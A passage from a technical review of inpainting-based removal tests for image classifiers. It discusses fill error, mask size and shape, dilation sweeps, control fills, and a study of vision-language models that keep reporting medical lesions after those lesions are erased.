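The program sets each missing pixel to D/6 + G/12, where D is the total brightness of the four direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) and G is the total for the four diagonal ones. A direct neighbour therefore counts twice as much as a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to 1. If the three neighbours on the right are lesion at a brightness of 80 and the other five are skin at 180, the missing pixel becomes 620/6 + 520/12 ≈ 147. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together. This method is close to harmonic inpainting, with diagonal neighbours added. The program then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could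 learn to find filled pixels by checking whether they exactly equal the weighted average.

To test how well each fill hides the mask, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify the replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes with the average colour and many more with noisy linear imputation. GAN fills were the hardest to detect, but Rong and colleagues still recommend noisy linear imputation because the GAN took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added features that weren't in the original image, such as new markings on a dog.

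An edit can reveal the class even without a mask. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) remove a feature by subtracting a pattern from the whole image, and they warn that a retrained network can then predict the class from unnatural traces of the subtraction. To prevent this, they add slight noise to the edited image and clean it with a diffusion model. They also argue that replacing pixels, even by noisy linear imputation, can leave enough real information in the untouched pixels to tell the classes apart.

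In an ordinary removal test, nobody retrains the classifier on filled images, so it cannot have learned which masks go with which class. Mask shape can still matter if the classifier already responds to that shape, because the hole has roughly the shape of the artifact. A classifier that has learned to recognise oval stickers may respond to a smooth oval with a faint edge, and a long straight strip without skin texture may have some of the effect of a ruler. When this happens, the output stays close to its original value and the test understates reliance, much as it does when inpainting leaves residue.

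No experiment described here isolates the effect of the fill itself, but the results for the grey birds hint at one. Inception-v3 correctly classified 13.3 percent of the grey silhouettes, although it had not been trained on silhouettes, compared with 8.9 percent of the images after inpainting. The backgrounds were the same, so the visible shape may account for the difference.

### Fills that the classifier has learned to associate with a class

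In the coloured-patch study, Nauta and colleagues directly checked how a skin classifier responds to fills. They inpainted a random oval in each test image that had no patches and compared the predictions before and after. The ovals lay near the edge of the picture and were roughly the size and shape of real patches. The retrained classifier's training data included fills, always in benign images, while the original classifier's had none.

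| Classifier | Sensitivity, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% → 87.0% | 53.7% → 55.9% |
| Retrained | 86.8% → 79.3% | 58.6% → 63.2% |

The fills made both classifiers more likely to label images benign. Of the 492 malignant images in the test set, the original classifier missed about 16 more after the fills, and the retrained one missed about 37 more.

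Nauta and colleagues see little evidence that the retrained classifier had learned to treat fills as a sign of a benign lesion. For most images the melanoma probability hardly changed, and the two classifiers gave broadly similar results. Many of the largest drops came from ovals that had covered part of the lesion. A few came from ovals that had covered ruler marks, which suggests that the classifier also relied on rulers. Several other drops had no obvious cause.

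Covered lesions explain why sensitivity fell, but not why it fell more than twice as far for the retrained classifier as for the original, since both were tested on the same kind of fill. The retrained classifier also gained twice as much specificity. Both differences are what one would expect if it had learned to associate fills with benign lesions.

Other explanations are possible. Retraining was meant to make the classifier depend more on the lesion itself, and if it did, a fill that covers part of the lesion would affect its predictions more. Or more of the retrained classifier's predictions may lie close to the decision threshold of 0.4, so equally small changes in probability flip more decisions. Comparing the mean signed change in probability for each classifier, using only ovals that miss the lesion, would help settle the question.

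Nauta and colleagues also found that, in the malignant images, filling the places where they had pasted patches changed the predictions much less than the patches did, which supports their reading. So a strong learned link is unlikely, but a weak one that lowers sensitivity by a few points would fit all of these results.

The main finding, that the original classifier relies on patches, holds whether or not the classifier responds to the fills. Removing real patches lowered its specificity by 21 points, while random fills raised it slightly. If the fills that replaced the patches also raised it, the test understated the classifier's reliance on patches. The result for the retrained classifier is less certain. Its specificity fell by only 0.6 points when the patches were removed, but a tendency to classify filled images as benign could have hidden a larger drop.

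In the whole collection, 2,506 of 21,804 images are malignant, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.51 bits. Knowing whether an image has a patch reduces that uncertainty by 0.095 bits, or nearly a fifth, which is the mutual information between patches and diagnosis. If every patch is inpainted but the fills are detectable, any classifier trained on the cleaned images can still get the same information from the fills.

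Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set if classifiers respond to the fill itself. Fills would have to be equally common in both classes to completely remove the link between fills and class. Since 46 percent of the benign images had patches, this means inpainting similar ovals in 46 percent of the malignant ones.

The same problem can arise even when nobody is trying to remove a shortcut, because many teams remove hair from all their images before training. In the sample that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled, dense hair was about twice as common in benign images as in malignant ones, so after hair removal a heavily filled image would be benign 69 percent of the time. A classifier trained on such images could learn to treat fills as a sign that a lesion is benign. Inpainting rulers in a later test would then add that sign to every edited image.

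### The argument from photorealism

Some researchers argue that these concerns are unnecessary if the fill is realistic enough. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini image editor to erase one object at a time from 210 street scenes, then tested Alpamayo 1, a model that predicts a car's path from camera images. They write that because the edited images look like real photographs, changes in the output can be read as "responses to the removed object rather than to rendering artifacts".

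Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they report no fills in places where there was nothing to remove. Some results look sensible. Erasing a traffic light moved the predicted path by 0.48 metres on average, compared with 0.35 metres for a car, although traffic lights take up much less of the image. But in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Without a comparison fill, we can't tell whether the model responded to the racket or to the edit.

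Chance is a third possibility, since the model samples its paths at random. When Panda and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random seeds, only 39.7 percent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. The edited images were the same each time, so the fills didn't cause this instability. The shift in the path is a distance and can't be negative, so random variation raises its average instead of cancelling out. The same is true of the MAD.

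Panda and colleagues also offer evidence from inside the model that their edits are realistic. They compared the model's internal representations of the original and edited regions using one minus the cosine similarity, and found values of around −10⁻⁷. They take the negative sign to mean that the inpainted region is more self-consistent than the original. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the true value can't be negative, and numbers this small are typical of rounding error in single-precision arithmetic. If accurate, they would also mean that erasing a bus barely changed the model's representation of that region, which points to a problem with the measurement.

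Panda and colleagues also set the images from all the other cameras to zero, in both the original and edited scenes. This can't by itself produce a difference between the two, but it could change how strongly the model responds to the front camera. Jain and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about blacking out input in this way.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, make a similar claim about realism but test their results more carefully. They erased objects from 307 everyday scenes with the image editor Nano Banana 2 and measured how much this changed the descriptions given by 19 vision-language models and 227 people. Compared with people, the models responded more to the removal of large or central objects and less to the removal of a person. Wen and colleagues state that neither the models nor the participants detected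 traces of editing, but their 14 quality checkers only had to judge whether the object was gone.

To see whether the editor, Nano Banana 2, had influenced the results, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 edited images with the older inpainting model MAT, whose fills sometimes have visible flaws. The differences between models and people remained. They also found that the amount Nano Banana 2 had changed the picture outside the mask correlated only weakly with the size of the erased object (r = −0.17).

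This is good evidence that Wen and colleagues' conclusions don't depend on the quirks of one inpainter, but it doesn't rule out traces that both inpainters leave, such as missing camera noise. Comparing the models with people on the same edited images helps, but it controls only for changes that people can see. This comparison is also an easier case than a removal test, because an error that affects models and people equally cancels, whereas it would remain in the prediction gap of a single classifier.

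A network may detect a fill that looks real to people. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 volunteers judged 64 percent of inpainted photographs to be edited, but also 28 percent of real ones. Detection software can use faint traces that standard inpainting leaves across the whole image. A skin classifier has not been trained to find edits, so it may well ignore these traces. It is more likely to use them if fills were more common with one diagnosis in its training images, even if no dermatologist could spot the fills.

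The argument from photorealism is therefore strongest when the fill is small and the classifier has never been trained on filled images, where the GAN results of Rong and colleagues suggest that the fill causes little disturbance. Even then, the remaining fill error can be substantial, and we can't estimate it from how realistic the fill looks. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, an editor told to leave the picture unchanged still shifted a model's answers 36 to 57 percent as much as removing an object did.

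## How mask size changes the measured gap

A mask that is too small leaves part of the artifact in the image, which tends to hide the classifier's reliance on it, while one that is too large also erases real skin or lesion. Even perfect masks can make one artifact look more influential than another, because artifacts differ in size.

In an invented example, a ruler and a covering of hair each raise a classifier's melanoma probability by 0.10. The ruler's mask covers 4 percent of the image and the hair's covers 15 percent. The fill also shifts the output by 0.01 for every percent of the image it covers, whatever it replaces.

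| | Ruler (4% of image) | Hair (15% of image) |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the artifact | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Measured gap if fills lower the output | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Measured gap if fills raise the output | 0.06 | −0.05 |

If fills lower the output, hair seems to matter almost twice as much as the ruler, but only because the hair mask is larger. If fills raise the output, the hair result has the wrong sign, and a tester would conclude that hair makes the classifier slightly less likely to predict melanoma.

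Fills could also lower the output in half the images and raise it in the other half. The mean signed gap would then be 0.10 for both artifacts, which is correct. The MAD would also be 0.10 for the ruler, but it would be 0.15 for hair because it counts the gaps of −0.05 as positive. If the classifier ignored both artifacts, the MAD would be 0.04 for the ruler and 0.15 for hair, so the MAD produced by the fills alone rises with mask size.

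### Masks that are too small

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LaMa to erase regions of everyday photographs for the explanation method LIME. In a picture of three rose hips, the mask left a thin rim of the fruit uncovered, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. With a wider mask, LaMa removed them. In other examples, the classifier's confidence stayed high when the mask followed the original outline and dropped sharply when the mask extended eight pixels past it.

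Nauta and colleagues were likewise concerned that inpainting might restore the coloured patches when their masks left parts uncovered. Lindl and colleagues point out that an object split between two regions may disappear only if the mask covers both. Masking a ruler's edge but not its numerals therefore might not remove the ruler.

Shimosato and Ukita (2024), in *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal*, measured how changing the mask by a few pixels affects the inpainted image. They pasted people onto photographs, so they knew the exact mask and the true background, and then shrank or enlarged the mask before filling it. The table gives the PSNR of the result in decibels.

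| Share of image masked | Mask 2 pixels too small | Exact mask | 2 pixels too large | 8 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 26.8 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| 10–20% | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| 20–30% | 16.2 | 21.5 | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| 30–40% | 14.4 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 18.1 |

A mask that is two pixels too small loses 4.8 to 6.8 dB, whereas one that is two pixels too large loses at most 0.4 dB, and one that is eight pixels too large loses at most 1.6 dB. Part of the loss from a small mask comes from the uncovered rim itself, which still shows a person where there should be background.

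These results favour a slightly oversized mask, at least for image quality. But PSNR weights all pixels equally. Masking eight extra pixels along the border of a lesion could remove evidence that a melanoma classifier uses, though masking eight extra pixels of plain skin would probably matter little.

### Why larger fills cause more error

With exact masks, PSNR falls by 13 dB from the smallest masks to the largest. Much of this drop occurs because PSNR is computed over the whole image, and larger masks leave more pixels to fill. If the masks in the two groups cover 5 and 35 percent of the image on average, the larger masks have seven times as many filled pixels, which would lower PSNR by 10 log₁₀ 7 ≈ 8.5 dB even if each pixel were filled equally accurately. The other 4.6 dB would come from a squared error per filled pixel that is nearly three times as large.

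The masks used in training also matter more for large holes. When Shimosato and Ukita trained their inpainter on the outlines of people instead of random shapes, PSNR rose by 0.2 dB for the smallest masks and 1.4 dB for the largest.

Garcia and colleagues had six radiologists rate the realism of 100 mammograms in which a diffusion model had replaced the lesion with healthy tissue. Each image received two or three ratings, and these ratings also tended to be lower where the lesion had been larger. The masks were rectangular, which made the fills larger than necessary, because a box drawn tightly around an oval has 27 percent more area than the oval. Fill size may not be the only reason for the low ratings, since large lesions can also distort the tissue around them, which the model left unchanged.

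Researchers who remove objects from images often limit the size of the objects they remove. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the picture, because otherwise the inpainter has to generate most of the image. Wen and colleagues used the same limit for their street and indoor scenes. Gurram and colleagues excluded lesions that covered more than 20 percent of a medical image, as well as lesions under 20 pixels and 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays.

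In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) allowed larger fills, up to 50 percent of the image. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint the parts of a photograph that an explanation method had marked as important, with the classifier's second-choice label as the prompt. When more than half the image could be repainted, the model often just added a new object of that class. Their prompt asked for such an object, so an inpainter told to paint plain skin should do this less often, although a large mask would still leave it plenty of room to add something.

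These limits are rules of thumb, and nobody seems to have shown that prediction gaps are reliable for masks below 30 percent and unreliable above it. A tester who drops every image with a mask above 30 percent also can't measure the effect of the widest dark frames and the densest hair, which may affect the classifier most.

Masked area affects a classifier's output most clearly when the fill is crude. Jain and colleagues' black squares, for example, changed more of the ResNet's predictions as they covered more of the image. Inpainting should have a weaker effect for the same area, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be zero.

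*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for inpainting, using skin images whose dark corners were filled in. Comparing the gaps for small and large corners doesn't isolate the effect of fill size, because a large corner is also a more prominent artifact. The differences between the paper's two fills are more informative, because the corners can't cause them.

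| Dark corners | Sensitivity: Navier–Stokes, Telea | Specificity: Navier–Stokes, Telea |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 87%, 86% | 30%, 30% |
| Medium | 90%, 88% | 26%, 30% |
| Large | 81%, 72% | 43%, 50% |

The sensitivities from the two methods differ by at most 1 point for small corners, 4 for medium ones and 9 for large ones. With a 9-point difference, at least one sensitivity differs by about 4.5 points or more from the value that true corner-free photographs would give. Errors that both methods share don't show up in this comparison, so the total fill error may be larger.

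### Shape and position

Two masks of the same area can cause very different errors. Suppose an image of 224 × 224 pixels has fifteen straight hairs that don't cross, each 200 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. Together they cover 12 percent of the image, as much as a single block of 100 × 60 pixels.

| | Fifteen hairs | One block |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 6,000 pixels | 6,000 pixels |
| Total length of edge | 6,060 pixels | 320 pixels |
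| Greatest distance from a filled pixel to a real one | 1 pixel | 30 pixels |
| Area after adding one pixel on each side | 12,120 pixels | 6,324 pixels |

Every filled pixel in a hair lies next to real skin, so its colour is easy to estimate, whereas the inpainter has to generate the middle of the block without adjacent skin as a guide. But the hair mask has 19 times as much edge as the block, and seams can form anywhere along it. Dilating the masks by one pixel also doubles the area of the hair mask but increases the block's area by only 5 percent.

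It isn't clear which of these differences matters more to a classifier. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with black squares between 14 and 56 pixels wide and found less bias with very large squares. A 56-pixel square has the same area as sixteen 14-pixel squares but a quarter of the total edge length, so the result suggests that scattered masks are more disruptive. However, large squares also leave larger parts of the picture intact, which could explain the result equally well.

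Cohen and colleagues also suspect that crudely filling a scattered mask can change a prediction even when the masked pixels are unimportant. They compared explanation methods by replacing the pixels that each method marked as important and checking whether the prediction changed. SmoothGrad came first for all the convolutional networks when they used crude fills (deletion, blurring or an average colour), but other methods did better when they used Stable Diffusion. They suggest that SmoothGrad did well with the crude fills because it marks pixels scattered across the whole image. If they are right, a crude fill of dense hair could change a prediction in the same way.

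Cohen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion handles isolated, widely spaced pixels poorly, so they grouped the pixels into 16 × 16 squares. Squares of that size would be a poor fit for thin hairs.

The shape of the mask can influence what the inpainter paints. A long, straight hole may lead it to paint another ruler. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) tries to reduce this problem during training by enlarging the masks, replacing them with their bounding rectangles, or adding random shapes. A tester could also use a rectangular mask for a ruler, since it would cover little extra skin, but a rectangle around a curved hair would cover mostly skin.

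Position matters most when the mask overlaps the lesion. If a lesion fills a quarter of the image and the fifteen hairs are spread evenly, about a quarter of the hair mask lies on the lesion and hides 12 percent of it. A ruler at the edge of the image may hide none of it. Removing the hair can then produce a larger gap than removing the ruler, even if the two masks have the same area.

Inpainting models also have difficulty completing an object when the hole covers only part of it. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022) avoided partly covering objects with its background test holes because no inpainting model at the time could fill such holes properly. Newer models are better at continuing familiar objects, but the border they generate for the hidden part of a mole is still a guess.

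### Sweeping the mask size

A dilation sweep can show how much of a gap comes from the size of the mask. The tester inpaints the same artifact several times, each time with a larger mask, and plots the prediction gap against the masked area. The original image doesn't change, so the artifact's true effect is constant and any change in the gap comes from the mask.

Take the ruler from the invented example, with a true effect of 0.10 and fills that lower the output. A sweep might give these values:

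| Masked area | Measured gap | What the mask covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | Half the ruler |
| 3% | 0.08 | Most of the ruler |
| 4% | 0.14 | The whole ruler |
| 6% | 0.16 | The ruler and some skin |
| 8% | 0.18 | The ruler and more skin |
| 10% | 0.27 | The ruler, skin and the edge of the lesion |

The gap rises steeply until the mask covers the whole ruler, then slowly as the mask spreads over plain skin, and jumps when the mask reaches the lesion. As the mask grows from 4 to 8 percent of the image, the gap rises from 0.14 by 0.01 per percentage point. Extending that line back to a mask area of zero gives 0.14 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.10, the true effect.

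The calculation assumes that filling the area under the ruler has the same effect per percent as filling the skin around it. That may be wrong, because widening the mask also moves the middle of the hole farther from real pixels and can worsen the fill in the area already masked. With a diffusion model, each new mask gives a different random fill, so the tester has to average over several seeds at every size. If the ruler lies against the lesion, the plot may have no range where the mask grows only over plain skin.

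Even without the extrapolation, the plot shows whether the gap depends on mask size. If the gap stays level over a range of sizes, neither residue nor fill size is likely to explain much of it. If it keeps changing, a gap measured with only one mask can't be trusted.

No published removal test of rulers, hair, ink or calipers seems to have plotted the prediction gap against mask dilation. In the nearest experiments, Shimosato and Ukita varied the mask but measured only image quality, and Lindl and colleagues measured the quality of explanations. Lindl and colleagues tried expansions of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a score that is lower when a small crop around the important regions is enough for a confident prediction.

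With LaMa, the mean score was −1.77 without mask expansion, −1.82 with three pixels of expansion, −1.73 with five and −1.69 with eight. With DeepFill, an older inpainter, eight pixels gave the best result. The best amount of expansion may therefore depend on the inpainter as well as the mask, but the differences are only about 0.1, while scores for the middle half of the images span more than 1.0. Lindl and colleagues also warn that expanded regions overlap, so erasing one can affect its neighbours.

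*Inference Dynamics* (2026) varies masks more thoroughly. It shrinks them, enlarges them, shifts them in four directions, deletes parts and adds false regions. For each change, it tracks accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst. It removes visual cues by reconstructing the classifier's internal activations, not by inpainting, so its results don't show the size of a fill's effect. The same mask errors would still be useful in a removal test. Shifting a mask is especially informative because it uncovers one side of the artifact without changing the area of the fill.

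### Comparing artifacts of different sizes

To compare the ruler with hair fairly, a tester can use only images in which the two masks have similar areas. Nebioglu and colleagues matched masks by size in this way when they compared ordinary inpainted photographs with copies in which they had restored the original background. Detection accuracy rose with mask area for both, so they compared the two within narrow size ranges. Where the mask covered no more than 5 percent of the image, accuracy was nearly perfect for the ordinary versions and no better than chance for the restored ones. Both versions had identical masks, so mask size can't explain the 44-point difference.

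Matching mask areas is harder for artifacts, because few rulers cover as much of an image as dense hair does. The images that do match may be unusual, with very little hair or a very large ruler. Alternatively, the tester can enlarge the smaller mask. In the invented example, enlarging the ruler's mask from 4 to 15 percent of the image would raise its gap from 0.14 to 0.25, the same as for hair, as long as the mask didn't reach the lesion. The equal gaps would correctly show that the two artifacts matter equally, but both would still be more than twice the true effect.

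Some published comparisons might change if the erased areas were matched in size. Shetty and colleagues checked whether a classifier was more confident that an object was present after they erased it than after they erased at least one other object in the image. This happened in 34 percent of cases, averaged over 80 kinds of object, and they attribute it to reliance on context. For instance, the classifier often missed a keyboard when there was no monitor beside it. But a monitor usually covers more of the image than a keyboard, so the larger fill may have contributed to the effect.

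The same doubt applies to the finding by Wen and colleagues that vision-language models respond more strongly than people to the removal of large objects. They also found that models with more excess sensitivity to size tended to agree less with people about which object mattered most (r = −0.61 across 19 models). If the models respond to fill traces that people can't see, larger fills would change their descriptions more, whatever the object was. Repeating the test with a second inpainter doesn't settle this, because its fills are also larger for larger objects.

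Regression uses all the images instead of only the matched ones. For each artifact, the tester fits

gap = r + bA + cL

where A is the percentage of the image under the mask and L is the percentage of the lesion under it. The coefficient b estimates the effect of fill area, c estimates the effect of covering the lesion, and r is meant to be the reliance that remains.

A larger mask usually means a larger artifact. If a long ruler raises the melanoma probability more than a short one, the regression counts that real effect as part of the fill's effect, and r comes out too small. For example, if the fills had no effect and each percent of the image covered by the ruler raised the output by 0.01, the fitted b would be 0.01, the same as if the fills had caused the increase. A dilation sweep avoids this problem because the artifact stays the same size while the mask grows.

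The estimate r can also be too large, since some editing effects don't depend on mask size. In the photographs that Nebioglu and colleagues studied, masks covered about 6 percent of the indoor scenes and 10 percent of the faces, yet the autoencoder round trip damaged the background of the indoor scenes more. Such damage occurs even when the mask is tiny, so the regression includes its effect in r unless the tester has restored the original pixels outside the mask.

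Testers should also report how much of the lesion each mask covers and repeat the analysis without the images where the two overlap. Nauta and colleagues left 131 images out of their insertion test because of overlap, and adding them back made no significant difference. For hair, excluding overlaps may leave too few images, and those that remain will tend to have small lesions and little hair. The check also depends on where the tester draws the lesion's outline, which is uncertain for moles that fade into the skin.

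## Control fills, expert readers and unedited pairs

A control fill measures how much the editing itself changes the classifier's output. The tester leaves the ruler in place and uses the same inpainting method to fill a region of the same shape and area elsewhere in the same photograph. Any change in the output then comes from the editing, since the ruler is still there.

### The corrected estimate

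Write x_c for the control image. As before, x is the original, x′ the erased image and x∗ the true ruler-free photograph, and the prediction gap is reliance plus fill error, e:

f(x) − f(x′) = reliance + e, where e = f(x∗) − f(x′)

For the control image, the original photograph already shows the real skin under the mask. The difference between the two outputs is therefore all fill error:

f(x) − f(x_c) = e_c

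Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels f(x):

f(x_c) − f(x′) = reliance + (e − e_c)

If the fill has the same effect in both places (e = e_c), the control image's output minus the erased image's output equals the reliance.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.70 for the original image, 0.45 with the ruler erased and 0.62 for the control image. The prediction gap is 0.25, but 0.08 of that comes from editing, so the corrected estimate is 0.17. If the control fill had instead raised the output to 0.76, the corrected estimate would be 0.31, and the uncorrected gap would have understated reliance.

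The correction makes the result less precise when the fills are random, as they are with a diffusion model. If each fill shifts the output independently with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two fills has a standard deviation of about 1.4s. Averaging four control fills in different places reduces this to 1.1s. The correction is useful only for the signed mean, because it makes the MAD worse. With one control per image, the MAD of a classifier that ignores the ruler rises from about 0.8s to 1.1s.

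### When the fill acts differently in the two places

The correction fails when e and e_c differ. If the ruler touches the lesion, erasing the ruler may also erase part of the lesion, whereas a control fill on plain skin would not. The tester can reduce this problem by placing the control region at the same distance from the lesion as the ruler. Residue is harder to handle, because a shadow that survives the erasure keeps f(x′) high and no control fill can reveal it.

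The effect of a fill can also depend on whether the ruler is present. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence and passes the total z through the logistic function. The ruler adds 3 to z, and a fill subtracts 1 wherever it is:

| Image | z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.98 |
| Ruler kept, control fill elsewhere | 3 | 0.95 |
| True photograph without the ruler | 1 | 0.73 |
| Ruler erased | 0 | 0.50 |

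The true reliance is 0.25, the prediction gap is 0.48, and the corrected estimate is 0.45. The correction helps little because the output is near its ceiling when the ruler is present, so the control fill can lower it by only 0.03. Converting each output p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), recovers z. On that scale the corrected estimate is 3, exactly what the ruler adds. Testers should therefore report the correction in log-odds as well as in probabilities, especially for confident predictions.

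Some artifacts don't allow a control fill. No other part of an image has the shape and position of its dark corners, and a rotated copy of a dense hair mask would cross the real hairs. Nauta and colleagues' random ovals avoided this overlap because they were in images without patches, but this also meant there was no matching image with a patch erased to subtract.

### A matched control for every erasure

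Gurram and colleagues made the fullest use of matched control fills in their November 2026 study. They erased lesions instead of artifacts and tested vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. A large change in the answer is therefore a good result in their study, but it would be a bad one in a test that erases rulers. Their design can be applied to artifacts much more safely than their numerical results can.

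Their main test uses 219 medical images, each with an expert outline of a lesion. For each image, they used LaMa to make one copy with the lesion erased and another with a region of the same shape filled in elsewhere. They asked the same question about every version of an image, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" They also included 288 unedited images without lesions.

They kept only edits that passed automatic checks. One check used a texture classifier to make sure that erasures and control edits looked alike. On the main test, the texture classifier told them apart with an AUC of only 0.56.

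Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as denied if the model says it is absent or refers the case to someone else. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

ESG = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

The ESG is the corrected estimate applied to decisions. It is the average of f(x_c) − f(x′), where f is 0 when the model answers "absent" and 1 otherwise. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit also scores 0, because it gives that answer for both copies.

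They tested nine commercial models and MedScope-4B, a small open model that they trained on images edited in the same way:

| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Reported the finding after erasure | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
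| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

Erasing the lesion reveals a difference between the commercial models that ordinary accuracy does not. Their accuracy on images with a lesion differs by less than 6 points, but the rate at which they still report a lesion after it is erased differs by about 20 points.

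The wording of the question doesn't explain the persistent reports. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, the commercial models' outputs never included a finding and always included a request for a better image. A warning that the question might name something absent made little difference. The remaining possible causes are the surrounding tissue, remnants of the lesion and the edit itself.

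MedScope-4B reported no lesion in 90.4 percent of the erased images and 14.6 percent of the control images. Editing probably did not cause most of the errors on the control images. The model was correct on only 84.9 percent of the original and control images combined, so it must miss many of the same lesions in the unedited photographs.

A later test shows why the control matters. MedScope-4B had seen very few examples of pneumothorax in training, and it answered "absent" on all 100 new X-rays that showed the condition, as well as on the erased copies. Judged on the erased copies alone, it looks perfect, but its ESG was zero.

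### Is the model detecting the edit?

LaMa's fills leave traces. Gurram and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish control-edited images from unedited ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.826. Both kinds of image show the lesion, so the network had to rely on signs of editing. MedScope-4B could have learned to use the same signs.

A version of the model trained with erasures but no control edits classified 43.2 percent of intact lesions as absent after a control edit with Telea's method, which was not used in its training. Adding control edits to the training images lowered this to 16.0 percent. Without them, the lesion was gone in nearly every edited training image, so the model learned to treat editing itself as evidence that the lesion was absent.

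To check whether editing the lesion site has a distinct effect, they made several partial edits with LaMa and tested them on an early version of MedScope-4B, using 143 lesions that the model had found in the original images.

| Edit | Lesion denied |
|---|---|
| Same-shaped region filled elsewhere | 4.2% |
| Lesion erased, then its original pixels pasted back | 7.0% |
| Ring filled around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
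| Half of the mask erased | 19.6% |
| Whole mask erased | 86.7% |

Pasting the lesion back restores the evidence but leaves traces around it, and the model then found nearly all the lesions again. The ring starts two pixels outside the lesion, so it puts synthetic pixels next to the lesion without covering it. If the model had mainly been detecting edits at that location, both edits should have produced far more denials.

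The ring also tests the assumption that a fill has the same effect in both places. With LaMa, using the ring as the control instead of the distant region lowers the corrected estimate only from 82.5 to 79.0 points. With Telea's method, the model classified 20.3 percent of the lesions as absent after a ring edit and 12.6 percent after a distant one. This 7.7-point difference met the team's criterion for a site effect, though its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 15.4. The untrained base model showed a 4.6-point difference on its own set of lesions, so some of the effect may come from blur around the lesion rather than from training.

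Erasing half of the lesion produced an effect 15.4 points above the distant control, compared with 82.5 points for erasing all of it. The model could usually still recognise the lesion from the visible half. If a classifier responds to rulers in the same way, a mask that misses half of each ruler could hide most of the classifier's reliance on them.

Gurram and colleagues then remade the edits on 125 images with other tools. MedScope-4B's ESG was 0.752 with LaMa and 0.720 with tissue copied from elsewhere in the image, the two methods in its training data. It fell to 0.664 with Telea and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion. The fall suggests that editing traces familiar from training helped the model somewhat, but most of its ESG remained.

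The choice of inpainting tool also affected a commercial model not involved in this training. Gemini 4 Argon's ESG was 0.560 with Telea and 0.392 with Stable Diffusion for the same lesions and masks, so subtracting a control evidently doesn't make the result independent of the fill. This may be because Stable Diffusion sometimes paints something like the lesion back in, which would affect the erased image but not the control.

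Another check used only the 111 erasures that the ResNet-18 rated no more suspicious than a typical control edit. MedScope-4B's ESG on these was 0.640, still 0.27 above the best of the three commercial models. But MedScope-4B reported the finding in 16.2 percent of these erasures, compared with 2.8 percent of the more visible ones. Either the model relies on edit traces when they are detectable, or the least visible erasures also leave more of the lesion behind. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

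### Why the gap grows with lesion size

MedScope-4B's ESG rose steadily with the area of the lesion. Since its denials and reports on the erased images add up to 100 percent, the published figures also give its rate of denial after a control edit:

| Lesion size | Reported after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 18.2% | 27.3% | 0.545 |
| Second quarter | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0.741 |
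| Third quarter | 5.5% | 10.9% | 0.836 |
| Largest quarter | 1.8% | 7.3% | 0.909 |

Denials after control edits fell as lesion size increased. Larger lesions need larger fills, but a stronger response to larger edits cannot alone explain the rise in ESG, because it should also have increased these denials. Their fall accounts for 20 of the 36 points by which ESG rose, most likely because large lesions are easier to see. The remaining 16 points come from fewer reports after erasure. Larger fill traces could still contribute to those 16 points if they affect the model only when the lesion is gone.

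Gemini 4 Argon's ESG showed no such trend, with values of 0.400, 0.556, 0.418 and 0.509 from the smallest lesions to the largest. GPT-6 Astra's ESG was lowest, at 0.218, on the largest lesions.

### What expert readers can judge

A control fill can't show whether the erasure worked, so Gurram and colleagues had a radiologist with 8 years of practice and a gastroenterologist with 20 read 212 images without knowing which had been edited. For each image, they said whether it looked edited and whether the finding was present. The team used the radiologist's answers for the radiology images and the gastroenterologist's for the colonoscopy images.

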